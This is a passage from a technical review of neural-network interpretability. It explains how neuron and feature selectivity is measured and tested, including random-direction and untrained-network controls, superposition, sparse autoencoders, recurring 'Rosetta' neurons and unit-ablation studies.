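They also trained a simple classifier on each autoencoder's features, deleted the features that mattered most for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. Accuracy tended to fall more for autoencoders with higher average scores. When they deleted four features, the drop in accuracy for CLIP had a correlation of 0.86 with the Tversky score and 0.65 with the MonoSemanticity score, while for DINOv3 the two correlations were almost equal. I think this is weak evidence about monosemanticity itself, because autoencoders that allow fewer active features per image often had both higher Tversky scores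 and larger drops in accuracy, so sparsity may account for part of the correlation.

Similarity between inputs also differs from shared meaning. A feature for grass may activate for football matches, cows and gardens. It has one clear meaning, but its images have little else in common, so its Tversky score will be low. A feature that activates for surfboards and seagulls has two meanings, but its images may all show beaches, so its score could be high. Filus and Pokuciński accept that their score works best where concepts occur in regular surroundings, as in natural photographs.

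Averaging over pairs can also hide a second meaning. Suppose that 90 per cent of the images that activate a unit show cats and 10 per cent show buses. Two randomly chosen images then show the same thing 82 per cent of the time. If matching pairs have a similarity of 0.6 and mixed pairs 0.1, the unit scores 0.51, not far below the 0.6 that a unit activated only by cats would score.

Finally, both scores use only the images that activate the unit, so a unit that responds to one Monarch butterfly in twenty can score as well as one that responds to all of them. The scores can help researchers choose which of many thousands of units to examine first, but they cannot replace labeling a unit and testing that label.

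### Choosing inputs that could prove the label wrong

A fair test samples from the whole range of activations, including zero. A tester can divide the range into bands, judge some inputs from each, and weight the results by the number of inputs in the band. Suppose that out of 100,000 passages, 100 activate a neuron strongly, 900 weakly and 99,000 not at all. The label fits all of the strongly activating passages, half of the weakly activating ones and 1 per cent of the rest. Judged on the top passages alone, the label looks perfect. If any activation counts, the label fits 550 of the 1,000 activating passages, a precision of 0.55, and the neuron activates on 550 of the 1,540 passages that fit the label, a recall of 0.36.

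Without the weights, the few strong activations count far too much, as they do in top-and-random scoring. But bands do not measure recall well when the concept is rare. If we judge fifty passages from the group with no activation, we will probably find none that fit the label and estimate a recall of 1. If we find one, it stands for 1,980 passages and the estimate drops to 0.22. It is better to collect inputs that fit the label without looking at the activations, as Huang and colleagues did.

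Near misses, inputs that almost fit the label, test whether its limits are right. For the feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", useful near misses include "please stop", "don't go" and "can't stop". Random text contains few of these, so someone has to write or search for them.

The test inputs should also be new, because testing a label on the same excerpts used to choose it is circular. Different excerpts from the same collection are better, but neuron 221's label would have held for other Quora questions too. Only excerpts from a different collection could have shown that it didn't hold more generally.

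It also helps to write down the prediction beforehand, including the threshold, the inputs and the result that would count as failure. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability research relies too much on striking examples, and that researchers should be most suspicious of the most intuitive results. They show how to strengthen a claim in steps, starting with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network's function", which is too vague for any result to contradict. The next version, "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons", can be false, but finding some would prove little, since they might exist by chance or for other reasons.

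A better claim predicts that removing selective neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version is about a specific feature. For example, it might predict that removing a curve-selective neuron will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. If so, removing a curve-selective direction spread over many neurons should lower accuracy more than removing the single neuron.

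## Checking that a single neuron is the right thing to measure

A neuron's label can stay accurate on new inputs even if the neuron is the wrong unit to measure. A network may represent curves, for example, with a weighted combination of many neurons, called a direction. A single neuron is a direction in which every weight but one is zero, and training doesn't guarantee that these are the useful directions. A simple check is to repeat the measurement on randomly chosen directions.

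### Comparing units with random directions

Szegedy and colleagues made this comparison by eye in 2013. For single units in an image network, they collected the pictures that produced the highest activations. They then drew random weights for all the units in a layer and collected the pictures that produced the highest weighted sums. Both sets had recognisable themes, and neither looked more coherent. On this evidence, the information lies in the layer's whole pattern of activity, and a single unit is no better to measure than any other weighted sum of the layer's units.

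Bau and colleagues tested that conclusion with Network Dissection, their method of comparing feature maps with labelled pixels. They counted how many different concepts matched at least one of the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, then rotated the layer and counted again.

A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted sum of all the units, with weights that preserve the distances between activity patterns. Suppose one unit responds to cats with activation c and another responds to buses with activation b. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new units, (c + b)/√2 and (c − b)/√2. The first responds to both cats and buses. The rotation loses no information, because the sum of the new units divided by √2 is c, and their difference divided by √2 is b. In a random rotation of 256 units, a typical weight is about 1/16, so each new unit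 combines small contributions from all the original units.

Rotation reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. If most directions were interpretable, rotation would have changed which concepts had a matching unit but not how many did.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the number fell in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations, they also froze the lower layers of one AlexNet and retrained its upper layers from scratch, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate even when the units of one are much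 easier to name.

The conflict with the 2013 result seems to come partly from how the two groups judged a match. Top examples alone are a poor basis for comparing single units with other directions. The top pictures for some rotated directions looked very consistent, and one such direction seemed to detect heads. But when Zhou and colleagues scored it on the whole dataset, it matched the labelled heads less well than the best single unit did. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators likewise found patterns in random directions in BERT about as often as in neurons.

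Still, outperforming random directions shows only that the units are better than arbitrary axes, not that they are the best ones. Bau and colleagues themselves expected many concepts to align with a combination of several units.

The result also depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training. Bau and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the number of concepts with a matching unit, while accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent. They suspect the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. This would fit Morcos and colleagues' finding that batch normalisation lowers class selectivity but raises mutual information.

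### Selective units that nobody trained

Another control is to test an untrained network with the same architecture. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and discarded its classification layers. They showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted each position in each feature map as a separate unit, which gave 43,264 units (13 × 13 × 256) in the last convolutional layer.

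Across a hundred random networks, an average of about 250 of these units per network responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (p < 0.001). At most about 43 would be expected by chance at that level. The units also preferred faces in four new sets of pictures, and responded much less to faces with scrambled parts. Their average face selectivity did not differ significantly from that of 158 neurons recorded in monkeys, although a test comparing the whole distributions found a difference. A classifier trained on 465 such units distinguished faces from other things about as well as one trained on the entire layer.

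These units would pass many of the checks in the earlier sections, yet the network had learned nothing about faces and had no later layers that could use them. Baek and colleagues also tested the thousand ImageNet classes and found selective units for 39. Classes whose pictures produced similar activity in the layer tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). Objects with a simple, regular layout, such as faces, seem easy to separate from other objects even with random filters.

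Training raised the average selectivity index of face-selective units when the training set was ImageNet with extra faces, but lowered it when the set was ordinary ImageNet. Even with the extra faces, the trained networks had fewer face-selective units than the untrained ones. A report that, for example, 2 per cent of a trained network's units are selective for faces should therefore also give the percentage for the same architecture with random weights, measured with the same pictures and threshold. If the two percentages are similar, the trained network's figure is not evidence that training created face detectors.

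Selectivity can also mislead in a system that people designed and fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each of its 3,510 transistors as a neuron, and each switch from off to on as a spike. Some transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the pixel being drawn, but their connection to brightness is indirect, and the tuning reveals little about what they do in the chip.

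Removing transistors one at a time was not much better. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 could be removed without any effect and 1,560 were necessary for all three games, which leaves 385 that mattered for only one or two. These carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, and might matter for quite different games, so calling some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. A useful explanation of the chip also refers to adders and registers, each made of many transistors.

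### Six features on four units

Even if units score higher than random directions, a trained network may rely on particular directions that are not units. Many hidden units in image classifiers respond to unrelated things. When *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) synthesised pictures to activate one unit in a fully connected layer, the result was often the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, whatever the starting picture.

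One explanation is that networks spread each feature over several neurons. In superposition, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes it, a network represents more features than it has independent directions to store them in. A small invented layer shows how this can work. It has four units and must represent six objects, so each object switches on a different pair of units:

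| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shoe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that every photograph shows one object and that all six objects are equally common. Unit 1 responds to cats, buses and trees, so its precision for cats is one third. Its mean is 1 for cats and 0.4 over the other five classes, which gives a class selectivity index of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. The other units are no more selective. Yet the pair of active units always identifies the object. Each unit carries 1 bit of information about the object, and the four together carry all log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits.

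The sum of units 1 and 2 is a direction that separates cats from everything else. It is 2 for a cat, 0 for a lamp and 1 for the other four objects, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out only the cats. Its AUC and recall at perfect precision are both 1, but its class selectivity index is still 0.43, because its mean is 2 for cats and 0.8 over the other classes. Someone who compared units with directions using only this index would see no improvement.

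The values of 1 for buses, trees, cups and shoes are interference, meaning that other features partly activate the cat direction. A purely linear network would pass this on to later layers. A unit in the next layer can remove the interference by adding units 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. That unit outputs 1 for cats and 0 for the other five objects, so it is perfectly selective even though every unit below it is mixed.

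The scheme breaks down when two objects appear together. If their activations add up, a cat and a lamp give 1, 1, 1, 1. So do a bus and a shoe, or a tree and a cup, so later layers can't identify the pair from this pattern. The other twelve pairs give distinct patterns, such as 2, 1, 1, 0 for a cat and a bus. But with that pattern, simple tree and cup detectors built like the cat detector would also output 1, although neither object is there, so the network would need a more complicated way to read the pattern.

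How much this matters depends on how often the features occur. If each object appears independently in 1 per cent of photographs, only about 2.5 per cent of the photographs with any object contain more than one. If each appears in 30 per cent, the figure is about 66 per cent. Superposition therefore causes much less interference when features are rare. It can also save many units, since a hundred units form 4,950 different pairs, each of which could represent a feature.

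To test whether a single unit is the right thing to measure in a real layer, one can train a linear classifier to detect the concept from all the units, then compare it with the best single unit on photographs that weren't used to train the classifier or choose the unit. If the classifier does much better, the unit's score underestimates what the layer represents. If they do about equally well, a single unit is a reasonable summary.

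### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists study a similar pattern in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory. Rigotti et al. (2013) introduced the term "mixed selectivity" for it, according to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*. A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to a combination of variables, such as what a monkey saw and which task it is doing. He et al. list mixed selectivity and polysemanticity together as a problem that brain and AI researchers share.

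Rigotti and colleagues showed that nonlinear mixing increases the dimensionality of a population's activity, as *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* explains. Dimensionality is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify all of the population's activity patterns.

Suppose pictures are either red or green and either round or square. Neuron A outputs 1 for red pictures and neuron B outputs 1 for round ones. Neuron C outputs the sum of A and B, which is a linear mixture, so it adds no dimension to the two from A and B. Neuron D outputs 1 only for red, round pictures. This is a nonlinear mixture, and it adds a third dimension.

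The extra dimension matters if a monkey must press a button for pictures that are red or round but not both. Suppose that a neuron further on can only compare a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. It can't solve the task from A, B and C alone. Whatever the weights, the sums for the red round picture and the green square one add up to the same total as the sums for the other two pictures, so the first two can't both be below the threshold while the other two are above it. With D, the sum A + B − 2D works, since it is 1 for the pictures that require a press and 0 for the others. Of the sixteen ways to sort the four pictures into "press" and "don't press", a threshold on a weighted sum can produce fourteen without D and all sixteen with it.

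A selectivity score can miss the neurons that are useful here. A neuron that is active only for the pictures that require a press has the same average activation for red and green pictures, and for round and square ones, so its class selectivity index is 0 for both colour and shape.

Mixed selectivity differs from superposition, although both make single neurons hard to label. In superposition, features share neurons because there are fewer neurons than features. In the monkey example, there are more neurons than variables, and mixing makes new distinctions easy to read. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* adds that mixing lets one population carry several variables while each interferes little with reading the others.

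Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to a single variable rather than a mixture. In monkeys comparing numbers, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* found some neurons that responded only to a number, only to its place in the sequence or only to the decision, and others that responded to combinations. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that models whose neurons receive fixed random inputs reproduced only part of the pattern seen in recordings, so random wiring does not fully explain the mixing.

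Bowers, Vankov and colleagues argued in 2014 that some tasks favour selective units. Someone remembering a list of words has to keep several active at once. If each word is a pattern over shared units, the patterns can blend into something ambiguous, like the cat and the lamp above, a problem known as the superposition catastrophe. The researchers trained a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back into the units at the next step, to hold several words at once. It developed units selective for individual letters and words, and more of them when it had to hold more words.

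This result and the four-unit example both suggest that selective units should be more common for features that often have to be active together, and mixed units for features that rarely are. If so, a classifier trained on photographs with one main object each may need selective units less than a network that has to represent several things at once.

### How far sparse autoencoders undo the mixing

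If the features are directions, one can try to find them with a sparse autoencoder and score them instead of the neurons. An ideal autoencoder for the four-unit layer would have six features, one for each object.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared the neurons of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B with the features of two sparse autoencoders for that model, one with about 16,000 features and the other with about 65,000. For each concept, they took the 80 neurons or features with the highest average activation. They then calculated what fraction of the combined set was common to all the concepts.

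When the concepts were four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 per cent for the model's neurons and 18 per cent for the smaller autoencoder. The larger autoencoder had less overlap than the smaller one on all five datasets. So the autoencoders reduced the mixing considerably but did not remove it. Some of the remaining overlap may come from features that are active for almost any word. Such features would be unselective, but they would not be mixtures of a few unrelated meanings.

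Overlap ignores how strongly a shared neuron responds to each concept, so Fereidouni and colleagues added a separability score. For one neuron and k concepts, it is

separability = √[ (H(average distribution) − average H(distribution for one concept)) / log₂ k ]

Here H is entropy in bits, each concept has its own distribution of activations, and the "average distribution" gives all the concepts equal weight. The score is 0 if the neuron's activations are distributed identically for every concept, and 1 if the distributions never overlap. A special rule gives a score of 1 to any neuron that activates for only one concept. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries in fourteen classes, the average score rose from 0.41 for the model's neurons to 0.62 for the smaller autoencoder and 0.68 for the larger. On a dataset of emotions, the increase was smaller, from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.45.

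Fereidouni and colleagues take higher separability to mean higher monosemanticity, but a feature can score higher without being more monosemantic. When the concepts are equally common, the number under the square root is the mutual information between activation and concept, divided by its maximum. In the four-unit example, each unit carries 1 bit out of a possible 2.58, so its separability is √(1/2.58), or 0.62. That is as high as the smaller autoencoder's average on DBpedia, although each unit responds to three unrelated objects. A unit that responded only to cats would score 0.50 by the formula, but the special rule sets its score to 1. The rise in the score therefore shows that the features are more informative about the concepts, but not necessarily that each responds to fewer of them.

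The attempts to erase a concept from the model are better evidence. Erasure worked better when it harmed the target concept more than the others. Switching off the neurons or features most active for the concept worked better on autoencoder features than on the model's neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. If each feature stood for one concept, switching it off should have removed that concept cleanly. Weakening each activation according to how likely it was to have come from the target concept worked better on the autoencoders in 38 of 40 comparisons. The features seem to separate concepts by how strongly they activate, and many still respond to more than one concept.

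### Neurons that recur across models

A different approach is to look for the neurons that are worth studying on their own. Rosetta neurons, such as the JavaScript neuron in the previous section, are good candidates, because a match between separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* finds them in three steps:

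1. Run the same inputs through two models and line up their activations by position in the text or picture.
2. Calculate the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. Each comparison used about 10 million tokens of text. For vision, the researchers matched image generators with models that analyse images, using 50,000 generated pictures. In both language and vision models, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons falls by about 60 per cent.

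The clearest numbers come from pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point. In the smaller pair, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17 per cent) recurred, compared with 5,178 of 98,304 (5 per cent) in the larger pair. Before training, the larger pair had only 106 matches. When the researchers shuffled the input positions for one model in other trained pairs, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. These controls are needed because the procedure keeps mutual best matches even if their correlation is weak, so it always finds some.

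#### Why the recurring share might shrink

The paper explains the trend as competition for a limited number of neurons. Each feature has an isolation score s, which is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. Features differ in importance, and the one ranked r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The network is assumed to maximise

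Σ importance × log(1 + s)

while the sum of all the isolation scores can't exceed a budget proportional to the number of neurons, N. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature helps more than further cleaning up one that is already well isolated. The best allocation is

s = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. The budget makes r₀ grow in proportion to N^(1/β), and the number of clearly isolated features grows at the same rate. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of β between 2 and about 1.4.

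Suppose β is 2 and the cut-off is at rank 100. The feature ranked 50th has an isolation score of 3. With four times as many neurons, the cut-off moves to rank 200, and the same feature's score rises to 15. In the paper's model, the expected correlation between the feature's neurons in two such networks is s / (s + 1), so the correlation rises from 0.75 to 0.94. The many features below the cut-off remain mixed.

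The theory assumes that importance follows a power law, so the fitted exponent alone is weak evidence for the theory. Its more interesting prediction is that Rosetta neurons should become more selective as models grow, while the other neurons stay mixed.

#### Whether the recurring neurons become more selective

The true features are unknown, so the researchers tested this prediction with proxies for monosemanticity. For language models, they measured how similar a neuron's output weights are to each token's vector. They then calculated the kurtosis of these similarities, which is high when a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. Average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. This kurtosis measures a neuron's likely effect on the output, whereas most of this report's other examples measure selectivity for inputs.

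For vision models, the researchers relied on GPT-5.4 to judge each neuron's coherence from the twenty pictures that activated it most. The share of neurons judged coherent rose with model size among the Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. To check these judgements, the researchers had GPT-5.4 predict which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron, and it was right 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. The test was fairly easy because five of the pictures were the neuron's next most activating ones and the other five came from the half that activated it least.

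A third measure, the kurtosis of a neuron's input before its activation function, gave similar trends in both language and vision models. The matching method could contribute to the gap in kurtosis, since a few large activations that coincide can produce a high correlation. That would favour neurons with heavy-tailed activity, though it doesn't obviously explain why the gap grows with size.

Rosetta neurons also became more specialised in larger language models, where the passages that activated them most came increasingly from code and mathematics. The JavaScript neuron from the previous section is an extreme case. It picked out JavaScript functions as well as the whole model did when prompted to name the programming language, and in half the time, because the model only had to run as far as the neuron's layer. The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on the functions this neuron had selected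 and, separately, on those selected by the neuron that did not recur. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell on new JavaScript from 6.73 to 3.02 after training on the Rosetta neuron's selection and to 3.23 after training on the other neuron's. Training on all the real JavaScript gave 3.01.

The image model DINOv3 is an exception to the scaling trend. Unlike its predecessor DINOv2, it showed no steady growth in Rosetta neurons with size. The researchers suspect that extra training constraints on the activity of intermediate layers changed how DINOv3 arranges features among neurons. Recurrence can also miss shared structure that lies in directions, which combine several neurons, because the method compares only single neurons.

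*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* also tested whether the recurring neurons matter to the model. In Pythia-160M, the researchers set 2,672 Rosetta neurons to zero, about 7 per cent of the total. This made the model's predictions much worse than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers did. The result supports studying these neurons individually, but the researchers chose them because they recur, not because they are selective. Testing whether selectivity itself predicts importance would require removing neurons according to their selectivity scores.

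## Removing selective units from image classifiers

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed units from image classifiers one at a time and found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage its removal caused. Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that selective units are crucial for recognising particular classes. The two results are compatible because the groups measured different kinds of damage.

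### Choices in an ablation experiment

The experimenter first has to choose a value to replace the unit's activation. The bus detector from the earlier examples outputs 10 for every bus and 0 for the other nine classes, so its average is 1. Fixing it at zero changes only what later layers receive for buses. Fixing it at 1 lowers its output by 9 for every bus and raises it by 1 for everything else, so later layers receive a weak bus signal even for boats and dogs. Another unit might output 5 for every photograph. Fixing that unit at its average changes nothing, while zeroing it lowers its output by 5 for every photograph. Zeroing can therefore make a unit look important even if it carries no information about the picture.

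In convolutional networks, Morcos and colleagues found that zeroing feature maps did less damage than fixing them at their averages, so they used zero throughout. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not reproduce this in general. In their fully connected networks, the better choice depended on the activation function, the training method and the order of removal. Zero usually did less damage in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, perhaps because later layers had already adapted to zeros. With a penalty on large weights instead of dropout, the average sometimes did less damage. Since neither value is neutral, reporting results for both is safer.

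For a unit in the last hidden layer, we can calculate the effect on one photograph exactly. Suppose the score for bus exceeds the score for boat by a margin m, and the unit has activation a and weights w_bus and w_boat to the two scores. Fixing the activation at a constant k gives

new margin = m − (a − k)(w_bus − w_boat)

where k is zero or the unit's average. If the new margin is negative, the network now prefers boat. The damage therefore depends not only on the weights, as it did for the yellow unit, but also on how close the decision already was.

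The result also depends on how one measures damage. Accuracy falls only when an answer changes from right to wrong, while the loss, the quantity that training minimises, also rises when the network becomes less confident in a right answer. One can average either measure over all classes or calculate it for each class separately. One can also remove each unit on its own or remove a growing set of units together.

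### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues were mainly interested in memorisation. They found that networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation also made networks more robust to removals, but it lowered the selectivity of feature maps while raising their mutual information with the class. This led the researchers to ask whether selective units are useful at all.

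They tested a small fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. For every unit, they measured the class selectivity index and how much the loss on test pictures rose when they zeroed the unit. They compared the two measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

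For MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was 0.095, so selectivity predicted almost none of the damage. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps was no more damaging than removing unselective ones. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of damage, so the result did not depend on the selectivity index giving low scores to units with information about several classes.

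Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying networks through such units could be misleading. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. This matters most in early layers, where a filter for vertical edges may help with every class, so removing it would hurt performance badly even though its class selectivity is low. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, adds that the CIFAR-10 network had 64 feature maps in its first layer and 512 in its last, so each early map was a larger part of its layer.

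An experiment on feature selectivity supports this explanation. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that removing units highly selective for edge orientation reduced accuracy more than removing units with little orientation selectivity. An important unit can therefore be selective for something other than a class.

### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues studied two convolutional classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One feature map in the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

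The overall number hides these losses because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test. With the same number of photographs in every class, the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

overall drop = (sum of the 365 class drops) / 365

Youth hostels account for 23/365, or 0.063 points, of the 0.2-point drop in overall accuracy, and bedrooms for 15/365, or 0.041 points. Together they make up about half of it. The test set had 73,000 photographs, 200 per class, and the network correctly classified 46 fewer youth hostels and 30 fewer bedrooms. Even if its accuracy on youth hostels had fallen from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would have dropped by only 0.27 points.

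Other units behaved like the bed unit. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". More than half of the units in the same layer, when removed individually, lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar pattern when 10 or 25 per cent of the filters in a layer of VGG-19 were removed. Some classes suffered much more than the average, and a layer's importance depended on the class.

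However, the largest of 365 drops will often be large by chance. Suppose removing a unit changed 5 per cent of answers from right to wrong and another 5 per cent from wrong to right, at random. Overall accuracy would stay about the same, but the class with the largest drop in Places would typically lose about 7 points. In ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and only 50 test photographs in each, it would lose about 14. A drop of 10 points is therefore weak evidence of specialisation by itself. Drops of 23 and 50 points are much stronger evidence, especially in classes that fit what the unit responds to.

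Zhou and colleagues ran a control that helps with this problem, in which they removed a random direction instead of a unit. They rotated a layer's activations at random, zeroed one of the rotated axes, and rotated the result back. The largest drops in class accuracy were smaller for random directions than for units in both AlexNet and ResNet18. A further check would be to find the worst-hit class on half of the photographs and measure its drop on the other half.

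They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average across classes, removing five units lowered accuracy on the chosen class by about 28 per cent and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent, while removing random units had a negligible effect. This shows that a few units can be very important for a class, but not that they are selective for it, because the researchers chose units by how much their removal reduced accuracy rather than by their selectivity.

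Zhou and colleagues correlated each unit's selectivity with the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused in any class, and with the drop in overall accuracy. More selective units tended to matter more to their worst-hit class but less to the network as a whole. The correlation was negative for the largest class drop and positive for the overall drop. Their plots show drops as negative numbers, so a loss of 10 points appears as −0.1, and a negative correlation means that removing more selective units does more damage. A negative correlation means the opposite in the work of Morcos and colleagues, who measure damage as a rise in loss.

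### Redundant units

Removing a unit can have little effect even when the network uses the information it carries. Suppose two identical units each add 3 points to the score for bus, and a photograph gets 10 points for bus and 6 for boat. Without one of the units, bus still wins by 7 to 6. Without both, boat wins by 6 to 4. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although the network needs at least one of them to choose bus.

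Amjad and colleagues therefore relied on cumulative ablation. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, on a similar set of clothing pictures, and on CIFAR-10, and averaged their results over 35 to 50 networks for each. They ranked units by mutual information and by a score called Kullback-Leibler selectivity:

KL selectivity = the highest value, over all classes c, of Σ p(a | c) log₂ [ p(a | c) / p(a) ]

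Here p(a | c) is the share of pictures in class c with activation a, and p(a) is the share of all pictures with that activation. They mostly used only two activation levels, on and off. The bus detector would score log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a unit active for five of the ten classes would score 1 bit. A unit that activates for a single picture would score only about 0.002 bits, so the score avoids one of the worst flaws of the class selectivity index.

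When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing random ones. This seemed to confirm that informative units matter less. But when the units were ranked within each layer, the result generally reversed, and removing the most informative or selective units did the most damage.

The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points, respectively. Two units in the second layer have selectivities of 0.8 and 0.9, and removing them lowers accuracy by 0 and 1 point. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across all four units the rank correlation between selectivity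 and lost accuracy is −0.6. In the real networks, individual first-layer units carried little information about the class, but the second layer depended on them. Second-layer units carried more information, but many were redundant.

Redundancy was clearest in the last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, which had 500 units. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network could no longer classify pictures, even though 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy. Someone removing these units one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

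The same problem arises in language models. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing the unit's output hardly changed the model's predictions. The paper's explanation is that training spread the feature over many units, so it recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

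Simpson's paradox doesn't explain everything, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and still found a negative relationship in the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network. Their networks were convolutional and used batch normalisation, whereas Amjad and colleagues got clear results only without batch normalisation and only for units that replace negative totals with zero. Inactive units can also create a positive correlation. In one layer, about 180 of the 250 units were never active, so they had no selectivity and removing them did no damage. This would produce a positive correlation even if selectivity were unrelated to damage among the active units.

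The effect of removing selective units also changes with depth. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, removed channels from one part of a ResNet-50 at a time, starting with the most selective. This did less damage than removing channels at random in the early and middle parts, but more in the last part, just before the output. This makes sense because the last layers have to supply the final decision with information about individual classes.

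### When removing a selective unit helps

The strongest evidence for harmful selective units comes from *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020), which removed each of the 4,096 units in the fc6 and fc7 layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, one at a time. On average, removing a unit slightly increased the loss, by a median of 0.053 per cent in AlexNet's fc6. But the increase was smaller for more selective units, and removing some of them lowered the loss. The correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43 in AlexNet's fc6, −0.32 in VGG-19's fc6, and about −0.1 in fc7 of both networks. Each correlation was measured within a single layer, so differences between layers cannot explain it.

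To see which classes benefit when a selective unit is removed, Kanda and colleagues examined 597 units in AlexNet's fc6 that were more selective than the median and whose removal lowered the network's loss. Removing such a unit typically made the network slightly worse on the unit's own class and slightly better on the other classes. As with the bed unit, the combined gains, here across 999 classes, outweighed the harm to one. A unit that adds a little to the bus score whenever it detects yellow could have this effect, because it helps the network recognize buses but also slightly raises the bus score for yellow flowers.

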